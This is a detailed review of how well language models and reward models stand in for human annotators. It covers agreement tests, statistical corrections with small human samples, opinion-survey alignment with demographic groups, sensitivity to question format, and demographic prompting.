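Results are weaker in languages with less training text. *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar, 2026) tested 17 models on sorting 5,000 Bangla comments into five kinds of hateful content and a neutral category. The reference labels were the majority vote of three graduate students. Even some of the better-known models often had F1 scores below 45% (F1 combines how many cases a model finds with how many of its detections are right). No model met the standard for a "human-like"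 annotator, and larger models were not reliably better than small ones. The models' explanations closely resembled the students' even when the labels were wrong, so a convincing explanation was little evidence that a label was correct.

It is hard to tell how much of this is due to Bangla, because the categories overlap ("offensive", "harmful", "harassment") and scores improved when Hasan and colleagues removed some of them. The models, which included GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini and o1, were also old by 2026 standards. The results are a good reason to check a model in each language before using it, but they don't measure what current models can do in Bangla.

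### When models agree with each other

Jin, Shen and colleagues (*TaP*, 2025) had six language models and three doctoral students compare the same 300 pairs of answers in Chinese. Any two students agreed on 77% to 80% of the pairs, while any two models agreed on 90% to 96%, even though the models came from six different developers.

Models can agree because they are all accurate or because they make the same mistakes. Suppose three annotators choose between two labels, and each is wrong on 20% of items. If their errors are independent, any two agree on 68% of items, and a majority vote is wrong on only about 10%. If their errors are identical, they agree on every item but the vote is wrong on 20%, so the panel looks far more reliable even though it is less accurate. Shared errors are plausible because language models learn from much the same text, and developers sometimes train one model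 on another's output. In AlpacaFarm, simulated annotators resembled each other most when they ran on the same underlying model, regardless of the prompt.

The Chinese data allow a rough check on whether the models share a taste that the students lack. If all nine annotators made independent errors around a common standard, the agreement among students and among models would imply that a student and a model agree on about 85% of pairs. They actually agreed on 83% on average. Such a taste would lower the figure, but two points is well within the uncertainty for three students and 300 pairs. Most of the models' agreement could reflect fewer careless mistakes. The students could also declare a tie, which gave them another way to disagree.

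That is mildly reassuring for questions based on university subjects, which were the only kind used here. It may not carry over to politics or religion, where one answer is less likely to be plainly better. The check also cannot detect errors that the students and the models share.

### Testing whether a model can replace a person

Because raw agreement is hard to interpret, *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes testing directly whether a model represents a group of annotators as well as one of the group's own members does.

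1. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 randomly chosen items, and the model labels them too.
2. The researcher sets one person aside. For each item, the researcher works out what share of the remaining people agree with the model and what share agree with the person set aside.
3. The researcher counts how often the model does at least as well as that person (ρ_model) and how often the person does at least as well as the model (ρ_person). Ties count for both.
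4. A statistical test checks whether ρ_model is greater than ρ_person − ε, where ε is an allowance for the model being cheaper.
5. The researcher repeats this for every person, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

For example, suppose three people choose A, A and B, and the model chooses A. If we set aside the third person, the model agrees with both of the others and the third person agrees with neither, so the model wins. If we set aside the first person instead, the model and the first person each agree with one of the remaining two, so they tie.

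Calderon and colleagues set a generous allowance, ε, of 0.1 for crowd-workers and 0.2 for experts. If an expert does at least as well as the model on 85% of items, the model only has to do at least as well as the expert on significantly more than 65%. A model that passes is therefore good enough for its price, but may still be somewhat worse than a person.

The study tested six models from 2024 and earlier on ten data sets. With the right prompt, at least one model passed on nine of them. The exception was MT-Bench, the task closest to preference labelling, in which experts compared pairs of conversations with language models. GPT-4o matched the experts' majority on 68% of its items, and two experts agreed with each other on 66%, yet GPT-4o did not win against any expert in the main test. Each expert had labelled only about 80 items, so the test could have missed a model that was nearly as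 good. Even so, the result shows that a similar agreement rate is weak evidence that a model labels as well as an expert.

Calderon and colleagues also prove that, for tasks with a fixed set of labels, the ideal annotator under their test always gives the majority's answer. This suits a researcher who needs one answer per item, but is less suitable for training a reward model, because giving only the majority's answer on questions that divide people exaggerates the gap between scores. The test is also easy to abuse, since a researcher can make it easier for the model to pass by recruiting careless annotators. Calderon and colleagues therefore ask researchers to publish the human labels and report how well the people agreed.

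The original test needs the same people to label every item, and preference data are rarely collected that way. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It draws a random sample of items, picks three human labels for each and measures how well they agree, using a chance-corrected score similar to kappa. It then replaces one of the three labels with the model's and measures agreement again. The test repeats this 300 times, and the model passes if, in at least 95% of the repetitions, agreement falls by no more than a tenth of the human disagreement (1 minus the human agreement score). If the human labels score 0.4, for example, the mixed labels may score as low as 0.34.

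The test covered 18 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and two versions of GPT-5.6, on 20 data sets of text, images, audio and video. Models passed in 35% of the 201 combinations, and in 47% when each used its best prompt. The task mattered more than the model. Every model passed the test on a set of restaurant reviews, but none did on a set about loneliness. People agreed almost perfectly on the loneliness set (0.90), and adding even the best model cut agreement to 0.61.

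The test worked well on one data set where the correct answers were known. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, eight passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

Preference data are harder to test this way because people often barely agree on them. Replacing one person with a model can then do little to lower agreement, and in simulations a model that answered at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2. Most of their data sets of preferences between generated texts, images, videos or speech fell below that. MultiPref, a set of text comparisons, reached 0.28. Replacing one person with Gemini 3.1 Pro raised this to 0.33, while replacing one with the small Llama 3.1 8B lowered it to 0.12. A model can also pass while sharing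 people's errors, or pass for the whole pool while failing for a smaller group within it.

### Correcting an average with a small human sample

Often a developer does not need a model that can replace people. Someone who wants to know how often people would prefer a new assistant to the old one needs a single percentage, and it is possible to correct a biased model's estimate of it. The method, called prediction-powered inference, dates from 2023. In the notation of this example, the formula given in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) is

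$$\text{estimate} = \lambda\, \bar m_{\text{unchecked}} + \left(\bar h_{\text{checked}} - \lambda\, \bar m_{\text{checked}}\right)$$

Here m̄ is the average of the model's labels, h̄ is the average of the human labels, and λ sets how much weight the model gets. The simplest choice is λ = 1.

Suppose a judge compares the two assistants on 100,000 prompts and prefers the new one on 70%. The developer picks 400 of these prompts at random and has people compare the assistants on them. On these 400, the judge also prefers the new assistant on 70%, but people prefer it on only 62%. The judge's figure is eight points too high, so the corrected estimate for all the prompts is 70% + (62% − 70%) = 62%.

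In this case the human labels alone would have given the same answer, because the judge's average was the same on the checked prompts as on the rest. Usually the two averages differ slightly. If the 400 prompts had happened to favour the new assistant, the judge's average on them might have been 74% and the human average 66%. The human labels alone would then give 66%, but the correction gives 70% − 8% = 62%, because the judge's lower average on the other prompts shows that the sample was skewed.

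*Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) lists another way to combine the two sets of labels, which is to replace the judge's label with the human one wherever both exist. This would barely help, because replacing 400 of 100,000 labels moves the average only from 70% to 69.97%.

The judge's labels save much human labeling only if they closely match people's. With 400 human labels alone, the standard error is about 2.4 points. If the judge and people disagree on 12% of prompts, the correction reduces the error to 1.7 points, which would otherwise take about 830 human labels. If they disagree on 35%, as in AlpacaFarm, the correction with λ = 1 raises the error to 2.9 points, so the developer would do better to ignore the judge. Choosing the best λ, about 0.24 in this example, avoids this increase but saves only about 20 human labels.

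The correction also depends on how the developer chooses which prompts to check. *Large Language Model Hacking* notes that a related method works however biased the model is, provided that the chance of checking each item is known and never close to zero. Checking only the verdicts that look odd would break this rule. Ordinary confidence intervals also become unreliable if a developer keeps adding human labels until the result looks clear. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) addresses this problem with intervals that remain valid whenever the checking stops. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) finds that keeping the model's probabilities can help, since verdicts with 51% and 99% confidence otherwise become the same label. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) presents a version of the correction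 that estimates averages for separate demographic groups.

These methods give an accurate average, but none of them corrects the individual labels. If the judge and people disagree on 12% of prompts, about 12,000 of the 100,000 labels are wrong by the human standard, and the check finds only about 48 of them. A reward model trained on the full set is therefore trained on nearly all the errors. Lowering every score by the same amount would not help either, because only the gaps between scores matter in training.

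Any fault in the human sample also carries over to the corrected estimate. If a quarter of the checked labels are copies of the judge's verdicts, the "human" figure rises from 62% to 64%, and so does the corrected estimate. If the people who check the labels are a dozen or so crowd-workers chosen because they agreed with the researchers, 62% estimates what such crowd-workers prefer, however many prompts they check.

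## Opinion surveys given to language models and reward models

Researchers have put opinion poll questions to language models, and more recently to reward models, to find out which groups' answers the models' answers most resemble. Pollsters question thousands of people and record their age, income, party and religion. This allows a broader comparison than a few dozen crowd-workers, who are too few to show whose opinions a simulated annotator's labels reflect.

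### From a poll question to an alignment score

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues set out the usual procedure in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023). They gave a model a multiple-choice question with lettered options and recorded the probability that its next token would be "A", "B" and so on. They left out the option of refusing to answer and rescaled the other probabilities to add up to 100%. The result is the model's opinion distribution. A group's opinion distribution is the share of its members who chose each option. Santurkar and colleagues use "opinion" as shorthand and do not assume that a model has opinions of its own.

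Suppose a poll asks how much people worry about some problem, and two groups and a model answer like this:

| | A great deal | A fair amount | Not too much | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divided group | 30% | 30% | 20% | 20% |
| One-sided group | 60% | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Model | 10% | 20% | 50% | 20% |

To turn the divided group's answers into the model's, 20% of the group would have to move two steps, from "a great deal" to "not too much", and 10% would have to move one step, from "a fair amount" to "not too much". That is 0.2 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.5 steps per person. The smallest amount of movement that does the job is called the Wasserstein distance. With N options it can be at most N − 1, so the alignment score for this question is

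$$1 - \frac{\text{Wasserstein distance}}{N-1} = 1 - \frac{0.5}{3} \approx 0.83$$

The model's score with the one-sided group is 0.60, where 1 would mean identical distributions. A study averages such scores over all its questions. The score counts steps between options because the options have an order. If everyone chose "a great deal", a measure that ignored the order would treat "a fair amount" and "not at all" as equally wrong.

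Two properties of the score affect the results below. First, a model that always answered "a great deal" would agree with most of the one-sided group every time, yet it would score only 0.80 with that group. Second, a model that gave every option 25% would favour no answer, yet it would seem to share the divided group's views, because it would score 0.93 with that group and 0.70 with the one-sided group.

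### OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA

Santurkar and colleagues built OpinionQA from 15 Pew Research Center polls of Americans. It has 1,498 questions, on subjects from guns to personal relationships, and the answers of 60 demographic groups. They tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. All 60 groups gave answers closer to those of the American public as a whole than any model did. Most models' answers differed from the public's about as much as Democrats' and Republicans' answers on climate change differ from each other.

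The four base models came closest to moderates, people on low incomes, Protestants and Roman Catholics. OpenAI's tuned models came closest to liberals and to people with high incomes and good educations. Two of OpenAI's models illustrate the difference:

| Alignment score with | davinci (base) | text-davinci-003 (tuned on human feedback) |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative people | 0.772 | 0.661 |
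| Moderates | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberals | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Incomes under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Incomes of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

The tuned model scores lower with every group, including liberals, who simply lose the least. Its gap of 0.06 between liberals and very conservative people is about a fifth of a step on a four-option question. (Public descriptions of these models are incomplete, so this may not be a clean before-and-after comparison.)

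Much of the fall comes from text-davinci-003's certainty. On most questions it gave a single option more than 99% of the probability, whereas people disagree even within one party. For example, it approved of Joe Biden with 99% probability, which matches the majority view among Democrats but not the spread of their views. Preference collapse would produce this pattern, but a survey of the finished model cannot show what caused it.

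Santurkar and colleagues note that the tuned models' profile also resembles that of the InstructGPT contractors, who were mostly young and university-educated, but warn that nobody outside OpenAI knows who labelled the data for its commercial models. AI21's tuned model kept the base models' profile, so human feedback does not always produce a liberal lean. The lean also varied by topic, and even text-davinci-003 matched conservatives best on religion. All nine models poorly represented the opinions of people over 65, widowed people and frequent churchgoers.

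In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) extended the method to other countries. Their data set, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 questions from Pew's international polls and the World Values Survey. They tested one Anthropic model, trained with human feedback and Constitutional AI. They measured similarity with a different formula, 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance, which ignores the order of the answer options. The model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.

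This model was also too certain. Asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, it gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, while 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose the economy.

Unlike Santurkar and colleagues, the Anthropic team found that the amount of human-feedback training had no strong effect on whose opinions the model resembled. This may be partly because the company's annotators were mostly North Americans who roughly matched the US census. The team studied only one model from one company, so it is hard to draw further conclusions.

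Both studies tried demographic prompting, which means telling a model to answer as a member of a given group. In OpinionQA, this brought most models somewhat closer to the target group, but it helped most groups about equally, so the gaps between them remained. In GlobalOpinionQA, naming a country made the model's answers resemble that country's, but in exaggerated form. About 31% of Russians say that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable, and 42% say it is acceptable. Asked how a Russian would answer, the model assigned these options probabilities of 74% and 0.5%. Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not make the model's answers most similar to those of people who speak those languages.

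### Later models

The original procedure is hard to repeat on newer commercial models because it needs token probabilities, which companies often hide. Some researchers instead ask a model to state a percentage for each option. The two methods can disagree, and *Speak vs. Know* (2026) measures how often they give different top answers for the same group and question. Other researchers repeat a question and count how often the model gives each answer. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) asks each question 20 times, using models such as GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4, and compares the replies with European survey data by country and social background. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) uses 101 World Values Survey questions in seven languages to test whether naming a country moves the answers of GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two other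 models closer to those of its people.

Language models still leaned towards Western opinion in 2025. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) tested eight models and found their answers closer to opinion in countries such as the United States, Canada and Chile than in Myanmar or Egypt. Changing the language of the question improved alignment in more than 82% of 240 comparisons. This need not contradict the Anthropic result, because an answer can move towards Russian opinion and still be closer to American opinion.

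Language models appear to match the opinions of different American groups more evenly than they did in 2023. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) reports OpinionQA scores, out of 100, for five newer models that stated a percentage for each answer. A version of Claude 3.5 scored 92.5 with people under 30 and 92.1 with people over 65. Its widest gap by education was between people with some college (93.7) and people who had not finished high school (88.8). The small open model OLMo 2 7B scored between 62 and 69 with every age and education group, and it was closest to people who had not finished high school. The choice of model therefore affects these scores more than the choice of group. Stated percentages may be less extreme than token probabilities, so part of the improvement since 2023 could come from the change in method.

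Demographic prompting still produces caricatures. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) found that models consistently overestimate how common a group's main opinion is. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reviews the field and concludes that models' answers are less diverse than people's, especially when the models are trained to follow instructions. It also warns that many claims of representative results rest on a narrow range of groups.

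### Reward models

A language model's answers show the end result of training. Yang (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, surveyed reward models, whose scores steer that training. Yang gave seven open reward models 493 OpinionQA questions, each paired in turn with every possible answer, and recorded the scores. The formula for turning the scores r into an opinion distribution is

$$P(\text{answer } i) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_j e^{r_j}}$$

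With two answers, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. Scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 become 64%, 24%, 9% and 3%.

The reward models' overall similarity to respondents varied widely, from 0.73 to 0.93 on questions from PRISM. But when groups were ranked by how closely each model matched them, the order tended to be similar across models. The average rank correlation between two models was 0.67, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. On average, the models most closely matched the opinions of people from the American South and people with less formal education.

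That finding is less solid than it looks from the 0.67. The models agreed closely on the order of income groups (0.91), political parties (0.83) and age groups (0.80), but much less on regions (0.45) and levels of education (0.42), the two attributes in the headline result. Models that rank the groups similarly may still reward different answers. On two tests of social stereotypes, the seven models showed no common pattern. Reward models with the same preference rankings can also produce different trained models, contrary to what Yang argues, because the size of the gaps between scores matters in the standard training formula.

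Yang also tried three forms of demographic prompting, such as telling the reward model to answer as if it lived in the South. The effects were small, and most reward models matched the target group better without the prompt, so a developer could not rely on such prompts to correct a reward model's bias.

One possible reason that reward models resemble less-educated Southerners, while chat models resemble educated liberals, is that many of the reward models' scores were close together. Scores of 0.2, 0.1, 0 and −0.1 become 29%, 26%, 24% and 21%, and a nearly even distribution is closest to the answers of the most evenly divided group. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) found that the most evenly divided groups in the Pew polls behind OpinionQA include people on low incomes and moderates, while people over 65 and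 widowed people are the least evenly divided. Yang's reward models did match people with incomes under $30,000 well, as the base models in OpinionQA had. But none of the groups they name is defined by education or region, so this explanation is unproven for the headline result. An easy check would be to see which groups come closest to a reward model that gives every answer the same score.

The two findings also concern different models, since Yang's seven reward models, all with about 13 billion parameters or fewer, do not include the one behind text-davinci-003. A chat model's answers also depend on its base model and the example answers it was trained on, not only on the reward. Strong optimization for reward makes the model almost always choose the higher-scoring answer, even when the scores differ only slightly. A reward model and the assistant trained with it could therefore resemble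 different groups even if both measurements are correct.

### Do the questions create the opinions?

Multiple-choice surveys may measure how a model responds to the answer format more than what it would otherwise write. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave 43 models 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a large government survey covering subjects such as work, income and health insurance. The models tended to choose whichever answer was labelled "A". When the researchers replaced the label "B" with "I", another letter that often begins an English sentence, small models tended to choose "I".

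The researchers then averaged each model's answers over different orders of the options. With this adjustment, base models gave nearly equal probability to every answer, even on whether a person had given birth in the past year, which most people answer no to. GPT-4 came closest to the human data, but its answers were closer to the census figures than to an even split on only six of the 25 questions.

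An even split is a reasonable answer to a factual question about an unknown person. But open models showed the same pattern on the Pew and World Values surveys, where they seemed to represent a group better the more divided it was. This undermines many claims about which group a base model resembles. The objection is less convincing for a model like text-davinci-003, which gave most of its answers with near-certainty. Santurkar and colleagues also report that their results held when they reordered the options and when they used other prompts.

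Order and wording still have large effects on individual answers. In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023), changing the order of the options moved Llama 2 13B's answers by about 46 points on average, compared with about 12 for typing errors. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues gave ten models the Political Compass Test, which has 62 statements and no neutral option. When the researchers did not insist on an answer, three of the four GPT models never picked an option and the fourth did so once. In a sample of replies that picked no option, taken from all ten models, 95% stressed that the model could not express an opinion.

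The researchers then required GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, the two models that complied best, to choose an answer, and varied the wording. Asking GPT-3.5 to "state its opinion" rather than how it "perceives" a statement moved its result further than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same test. When they asked for a short text taking a clear stance, each model reversed its position on about a third of the statements. Every reversal was from agreeing to disagreeing, which suggests that the multiple-choice format had encouraged agreement.

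Even so, both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart under every wording of the multiple-choice test. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the test on similar grounds, citing work by Rozado that found models leaning the same way on many different political questionnaires. The direction of a model's lean therefore seems more reliable than its size. But a model's general lean is weak evidence of its position on any one issue, and when the two models wrote longer answers, both moved to the right on most of the economic statements where they changed position.

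Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found similar problems in five larger models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They reversed the order of the options in 180 GlobalOpinionQA questions, or had the models reply with a number instead of the full text. These changes often moved answers by more than the typical difference between countries. Demographic prompting did not make the models answer much like a country's people. Even with an optimised prompt, the models' answers were nearly twice as far from people's answers as different countries' answers were from each other.

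In their clearest example, Khan and colleagues retested a report by Mazeika and colleagues that GPT-4o values lives differently depending on nationality. GPT-4o again showed preferences when it had to favour one country or the other, but it answered "no preference" every time that option was available. Khan and colleagues accept that models' answers may be stable in particular circumstances, and they recommend that researchers choose their methods in advance and try to disprove their own results. Röttger and colleagues likewise advise limiting claims to the setting tested.

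### What a survey answer says about labelling

The objection to forced choices is weaker for simulated annotators than for chat assistants. Few users ask a chatbot to choose from a fixed set of answers, but developers collecting preference labels ask models to do much the same. If GPT-4o shows a preference only when it cannot declare a tie, a labelling prompt that rules out ties will put that preference into the labels, and training can amplify it.

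The bigger difficulty is that stating an opinion in a survey is a different task from labelling text. Suppose a model always agrees in surveys that the rich should pay more tax, and a developer asks it to compare two essays, one for higher taxes and one against. It might choose the essay it agrees with, the better argued one, or the one that is fairer to the other side. Its survey answer is compatible with all three. The alignment score is even less informative, because it measures how far a model's opinions are from a group's, but not in which direction or on which topics they differ.

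Khan and colleagues also ran a test closer to labelling, in which models judged pairs of cover letters. GPT-4o had rewritten the letters to express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism, while keeping the content the same. Rating the letters separately instead of comparing them changed the measured preference on three of six cultural dimensions, but the largest effect was only 0.17. Asking for reasons before the rating had effects of up to 0.77. If a model's preference can change this much between two versions of one labelling task, a survey is a poor guide to how strong it will be in another task.

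Yang's survey is closer to real use in one respect, because training relies on the same kind of score. But the reward models scored bare survey options, while in training they score full answers to users' requests. Yang also tested only one question for sensitivity to the prompt's format. The rankings for that question were stable, but that is little evidence about the other 492.

A survey can help a developer decide which labels to check. If a question divides the public but the model gives nearly all its probability to one answer, regardless of how the question is worded or the options are ordered, its labels on that topic are worth testing directly. The developer can write pairs of answers that match in length and quality but take opposite sides, then show the model each pair in both orders. If the model keeps choosing the same side, its lean is affecting its labels.

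## Comparisons with the judgments of particular groups

An opinion survey shows what a group thinks about an issue, but not how its members would label a text. Some data sets allow a more direct comparison because they record each annotator's gender, age, race and education alongside the labels. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) combines five such data sets into a collection called DEMO, with 147,297 labels from 2,614 people in the United States. The annotators rated single texts, for example by judging how polite an email is, so these are not preference labels.

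### Same average, different judgments

*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) gives an example from DEMO. Four men and four women rated a crude Reddit comment attacking old men who make laws about women's bodies. Llama 3.1 70B then rated it once with no group named, once as a man and once as a woman.

| | Not at all offensive | 2 | 3 | 4 | Very offensive | Average (0 to 100) |
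|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four men | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 38 |
| Four women | 50% | 0% | 25% | 0% | 25% | 38 |
| Model, no group named | 0% | 7% | 40% | 52% | 1% | 62 |
| Model, told it is a man | 12% | 46% | 28% | 13% | 1% | 36 |
| Model, told it is a woman | 84% | 13% | 2% | 1% | 0% | 5 |

The men's and women's ratings have the same average, but the men all chose the second or third rating, while two of the women found the comment harmless and one found it very offensive. A forum that removes anything a quarter of a group finds very offensive would remove this comment based on the women's ratings but not the men's. A simulated annotator could match the average exactly and still get the spread of ratings wrong for both groups.

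When told it was a woman, the model shifted nearly all its probability to the comment being harmless. The alignment score used in the opinion surveys is 1 when two distributions are identical. The model's ratings scored 0.67 against the women's and the men's scored 0.75, so the four men's ratings were closer to the women's than those of a model imitating a woman. With only eight people, this example illustrates the problem but doesn't support conclusions about men and women in general.

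### The default annotator

Occhipinti and colleagues ran this comparison on 23 open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. The texts came from DEMO and were tweets rated for intimacy, Reddit comments rated for offensiveness and work emails rated for politeness. They dropped categories with too few people, including non-binary and Hispanic annotators, which left 971 annotators and 7,210 texts.

When the prompt named no group, the models' ratings were closest to those of White, college-educated annotators and were equally close to those of men and women. The average gap in alignment between White and Black annotators was 0.089 for base models and 0.047 for models tuned to follow instructions. A gap of 0.047 is about a fifth of a point per rating on a five-point scale. Most tuned models were closest to the youngest annotators, while base models were generally closest to the oldest.

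The education result depends on the task. On politeness, all 12 tuned models were closest to college-educated people, but on offensiveness, nine of them were closest to people with a high-school education or less. The racial gap was also smaller on offensiveness, at 0.023.

Part of these gaps comes from how many people from each group rated a text, since many texts had just one Black or Asian annotator. Suppose two groups are each split evenly between rating 2 and rating 4, and a model predicts exactly that split. The model scores 1 against a large sample from one group but only 0.75 against a single annotator from the other, because that annotator's rating is treated as the whole group's.

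To remove this effect, Occhipinti and colleagues kept one randomly chosen rating per group for each text and repeated the comparison 20 times. The base models' gaps shrank substantially, and a few reversed. The tuned models' racial gaps also shrank, but every tuned model remained closer to White annotators. They also checked how often a model's most probable rating matched the group's most common one, and on that measure the tuned models' racial gaps mostly grew. The finding that tuned models are closer to White annotators is therefore well supported, but the size of the gap remains uncertain.

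*The Ghost Annotator* (2026), a study of content moderation, also found mismatches between models' judgments and those of demographic groups, across models and tasks. On one of its data sets, different models most resembled different groups, so a developer cannot assume that all models default to the same groups' judgments.

### Naming a group in the prompt

Demographic prompting is an obvious way to try to correct a model's default judgments. Occhipinti and colleagues added one or two facts about the annotator to the prompt, such as race and age, and measured whether the model's ratings moved closer to those of people in that demographic group.

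The prompts helped 10 of the 11 base models, and on average they helped with every group. For tuned models the average effect was close to zero because gains for some groups offset losses for others. Compared with giving no instruction, naming the group brought tuned models closer to White people, men, and people with a college degree or a high-school education, but moved them further from women, Asian people, Black people (a change of −0.033) and people with graduate degrees.

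Most of the harm was on offensiveness, where alignment fell by 0.074 for Black annotators, 0.035 for both women and Asian annotators, and 0.087 for Black women. No minority group lost alignment on politeness. Larger models were closer to people overall but responded no better to the prompts. When the researchers rewrote the prompt as an interview in which the annotator describes themselves, tuned models lost alignment with all 16 groups.

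The next table shows how far each group's average rating differed from the overall human average, and how much naming the group changed the tuned models' ratings. All figures are in points on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Group | Offensiveness: real difference | Offensiveness: effect of prompt | Politeness: real difference | Politeness: effect of prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | −1.8 | −2.6 | −0.1 | +5.1 |
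| Black | +5.2 | +8.0 | +2.8 | +0.3 |
| Asian | −0.3 | +1.0 | −2.7 | +2.9 |
| Men | +0.6 | −0.4 | +0.5 | +2.0 |
| Women | +0.3 | +3.9 | +0.1 | +0.9 |

Black annotators found the comments more offensive than average, but models prompted to imitate them exaggerated the difference by about half. Women's ratings barely differed from the average, yet models imitating women gave noticeably higher ratings. Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that the prompt activates a stereotype of the group.

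Stereotyping cannot be the whole explanation, though. If the tuned models had started at the overall human average, a rise of 8 points would have moved them from 5.2 points away from Black annotators' average to 2.8. Their alignment fell instead, which suggests that they already rated the comments as too offensive. On politeness, the models started far too low (38, against a human average of 58), so almost any increase improved alignment, whether or not it reflected the group's views. The changes in alignment therefore reflect both a model's general miscalibration and its assumptions about the group. A cleaner test would correct the general error first and then name the group.

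The results also don't apply directly to preference labels, because the prompt would distort those only if it changed the ratings of some answers more than others.

Each tuned model in the 11 matched pairs was built on the base model it was paired with, so the comparison suggests that instruction tuning causes the uneven effect, though it does not show which stage of tuning is responsible. Using base models instead would not help much, because without a group in the prompt the tuned models were 0.077 closer to people than the base models were, a bigger difference than most of the prompting effects. Adding more detail about the annotator may not help either, since *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026), which tests combinations of attributes, reports that extra attributes can reduce agreement with people.

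### Estimating a group's average

In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue that a model can sometimes represent a group better than people can, including the group's own members. They ask the model what percentage of women would call a comment toxic, instead of asking it to play a woman and judge the comment. Nobody can observe that percentage directly, so people and models are both estimating it, and the better annotator is the one with the smaller error.

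If k annotators each make an estimate and a developer averages them, the expected squared error is

$$\underbrace{b^2}_{\text{bias}} + \underbrace{cV}_{\text{shared error}} + \underbrace{\frac{(1-c)V}{k}}_{\text{reducible variance}}$$

Here b is the average error, V is how much individual estimates vary around their own average, and c is the correlation between different annotators' errors. Only the last term shrinks as the developer adds annotators.

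Suppose 60% of women would call a comment toxic. People asked to guess this figure are 10 points too low on average, their guesses have a standard deviation of 20 points, and the correlation between any two people's errors is 0.25. The expected squared error of the average of k guesses is then 100 + 100 + 300/k. One guess is typically off by 22 points, the average of ten by 15, and the average of a very large number by 14. A model that always answers 72% is off by 12 points, so it is typically more accurate than the average of any number of these guesses.

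A developer could instead ask women whether they themselves find the comment toxic. If the women are a random sample, the average of their answers is unbiased, but each answer is only a yes or a no, so an average of a few answers is imprecise. The typical error is 24 points with four women, and it takes 17 women to match the model's accuracy.

Amin and colleagues tested this on 120 online comments. About 55 women and 54 men had given their own ratings of each comment, and the researchers added ratings from non-binary people. The models and a separate set of people, who had not seen the ratings, then guessed the percentages for each group. In the main comparison, a single estimate from any of three GPT models had a lower error for all three groups than a single person's guess. People tended to guess too low, and women were much worse than men at guessing men's ratings. A single model estimate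 of women's views was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's ratings.

A model's estimate worth four direct ratings saves money for a developer who would otherwise pay for one or two labels per comment, but it is not very accurate. On a comment that divides women 60 to 40, it would typically be off by 24 points. Collecting more estimates from the same model would barely help, because most of the model's error is bias.

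Letting a model reason before it answered often made its estimates worse. Amin and colleagues call the main cause "criterion drift", in which the model stops estimating how people would react and starts applying a definition of toxicity. For example, Qwen3 32B reasoned that non-binary people were not the target of a comment saying that men are trash, and estimated that 42% of them would call it toxic, when 89% did. The drift usually lowered estimates, so it made models that had been guessing too high, such as Qwen3 8B, more accurate and those that had been guessing too low less accurate.

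The advantage also weakens for small groups. Amin and colleagues compared 16 models' estimates of how progressively narrower groups rated the safety of chatbot conversations in the DICES dataset. All 16 made larger errors for college-educated women than for college-educated people in general, and still larger ones for college-educated Black or Latino women. Errors were also generally larger for less common racial groups.

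Some of that increase would appear even if the models were equally accurate for every group, because the measured percentages are less reliable for small groups. That cannot explain all of it, since several models made smaller errors for young men with little education than for young people overall. The non-binary results are also uncertain, because the "true" percentage came from about 15 people per comment and could easily be 13 points off on a divisive comment.

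A model asked how women would react could estimate the reaction of people in general and often be nearly right, so a low error does not prove that its estimates are specific to the group. Amin and colleagues therefore tested whether estimates for two groups differed on the same comments, and in the same direction, as the groups' real ratings. For differences between women and men, the best models did about as well as people. For differences between men and non-binary people, the correlation was 0.31 for people guessing about their own group and below 0.1 for several models, including Qwen3 32B with reasoning. Only GPT-5.1 with low or moderate reasoning came close to the human figure. Even 0.31 is a weak correlation, so the task is hard for people as well as models.

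### Playing a member and estimating a percentage

The two studies seem to disagree about whether a model can represent a group, mostly because they address different questions. Suppose a model correctly estimates that 40% of a group would find a comment offensive. If a developer asks for the percentage, the model should answer 40%. If the developer tells it to answer as one member of the group, it may reasonably give the likelier verdict, "not offensive", every time. Those answers would badly misrepresent the group's distribution of opinion even though the model's estimate was accurate. Amin and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Meister and colleagues that models describe a group's range of opinion better than they reproduce it through role-play.

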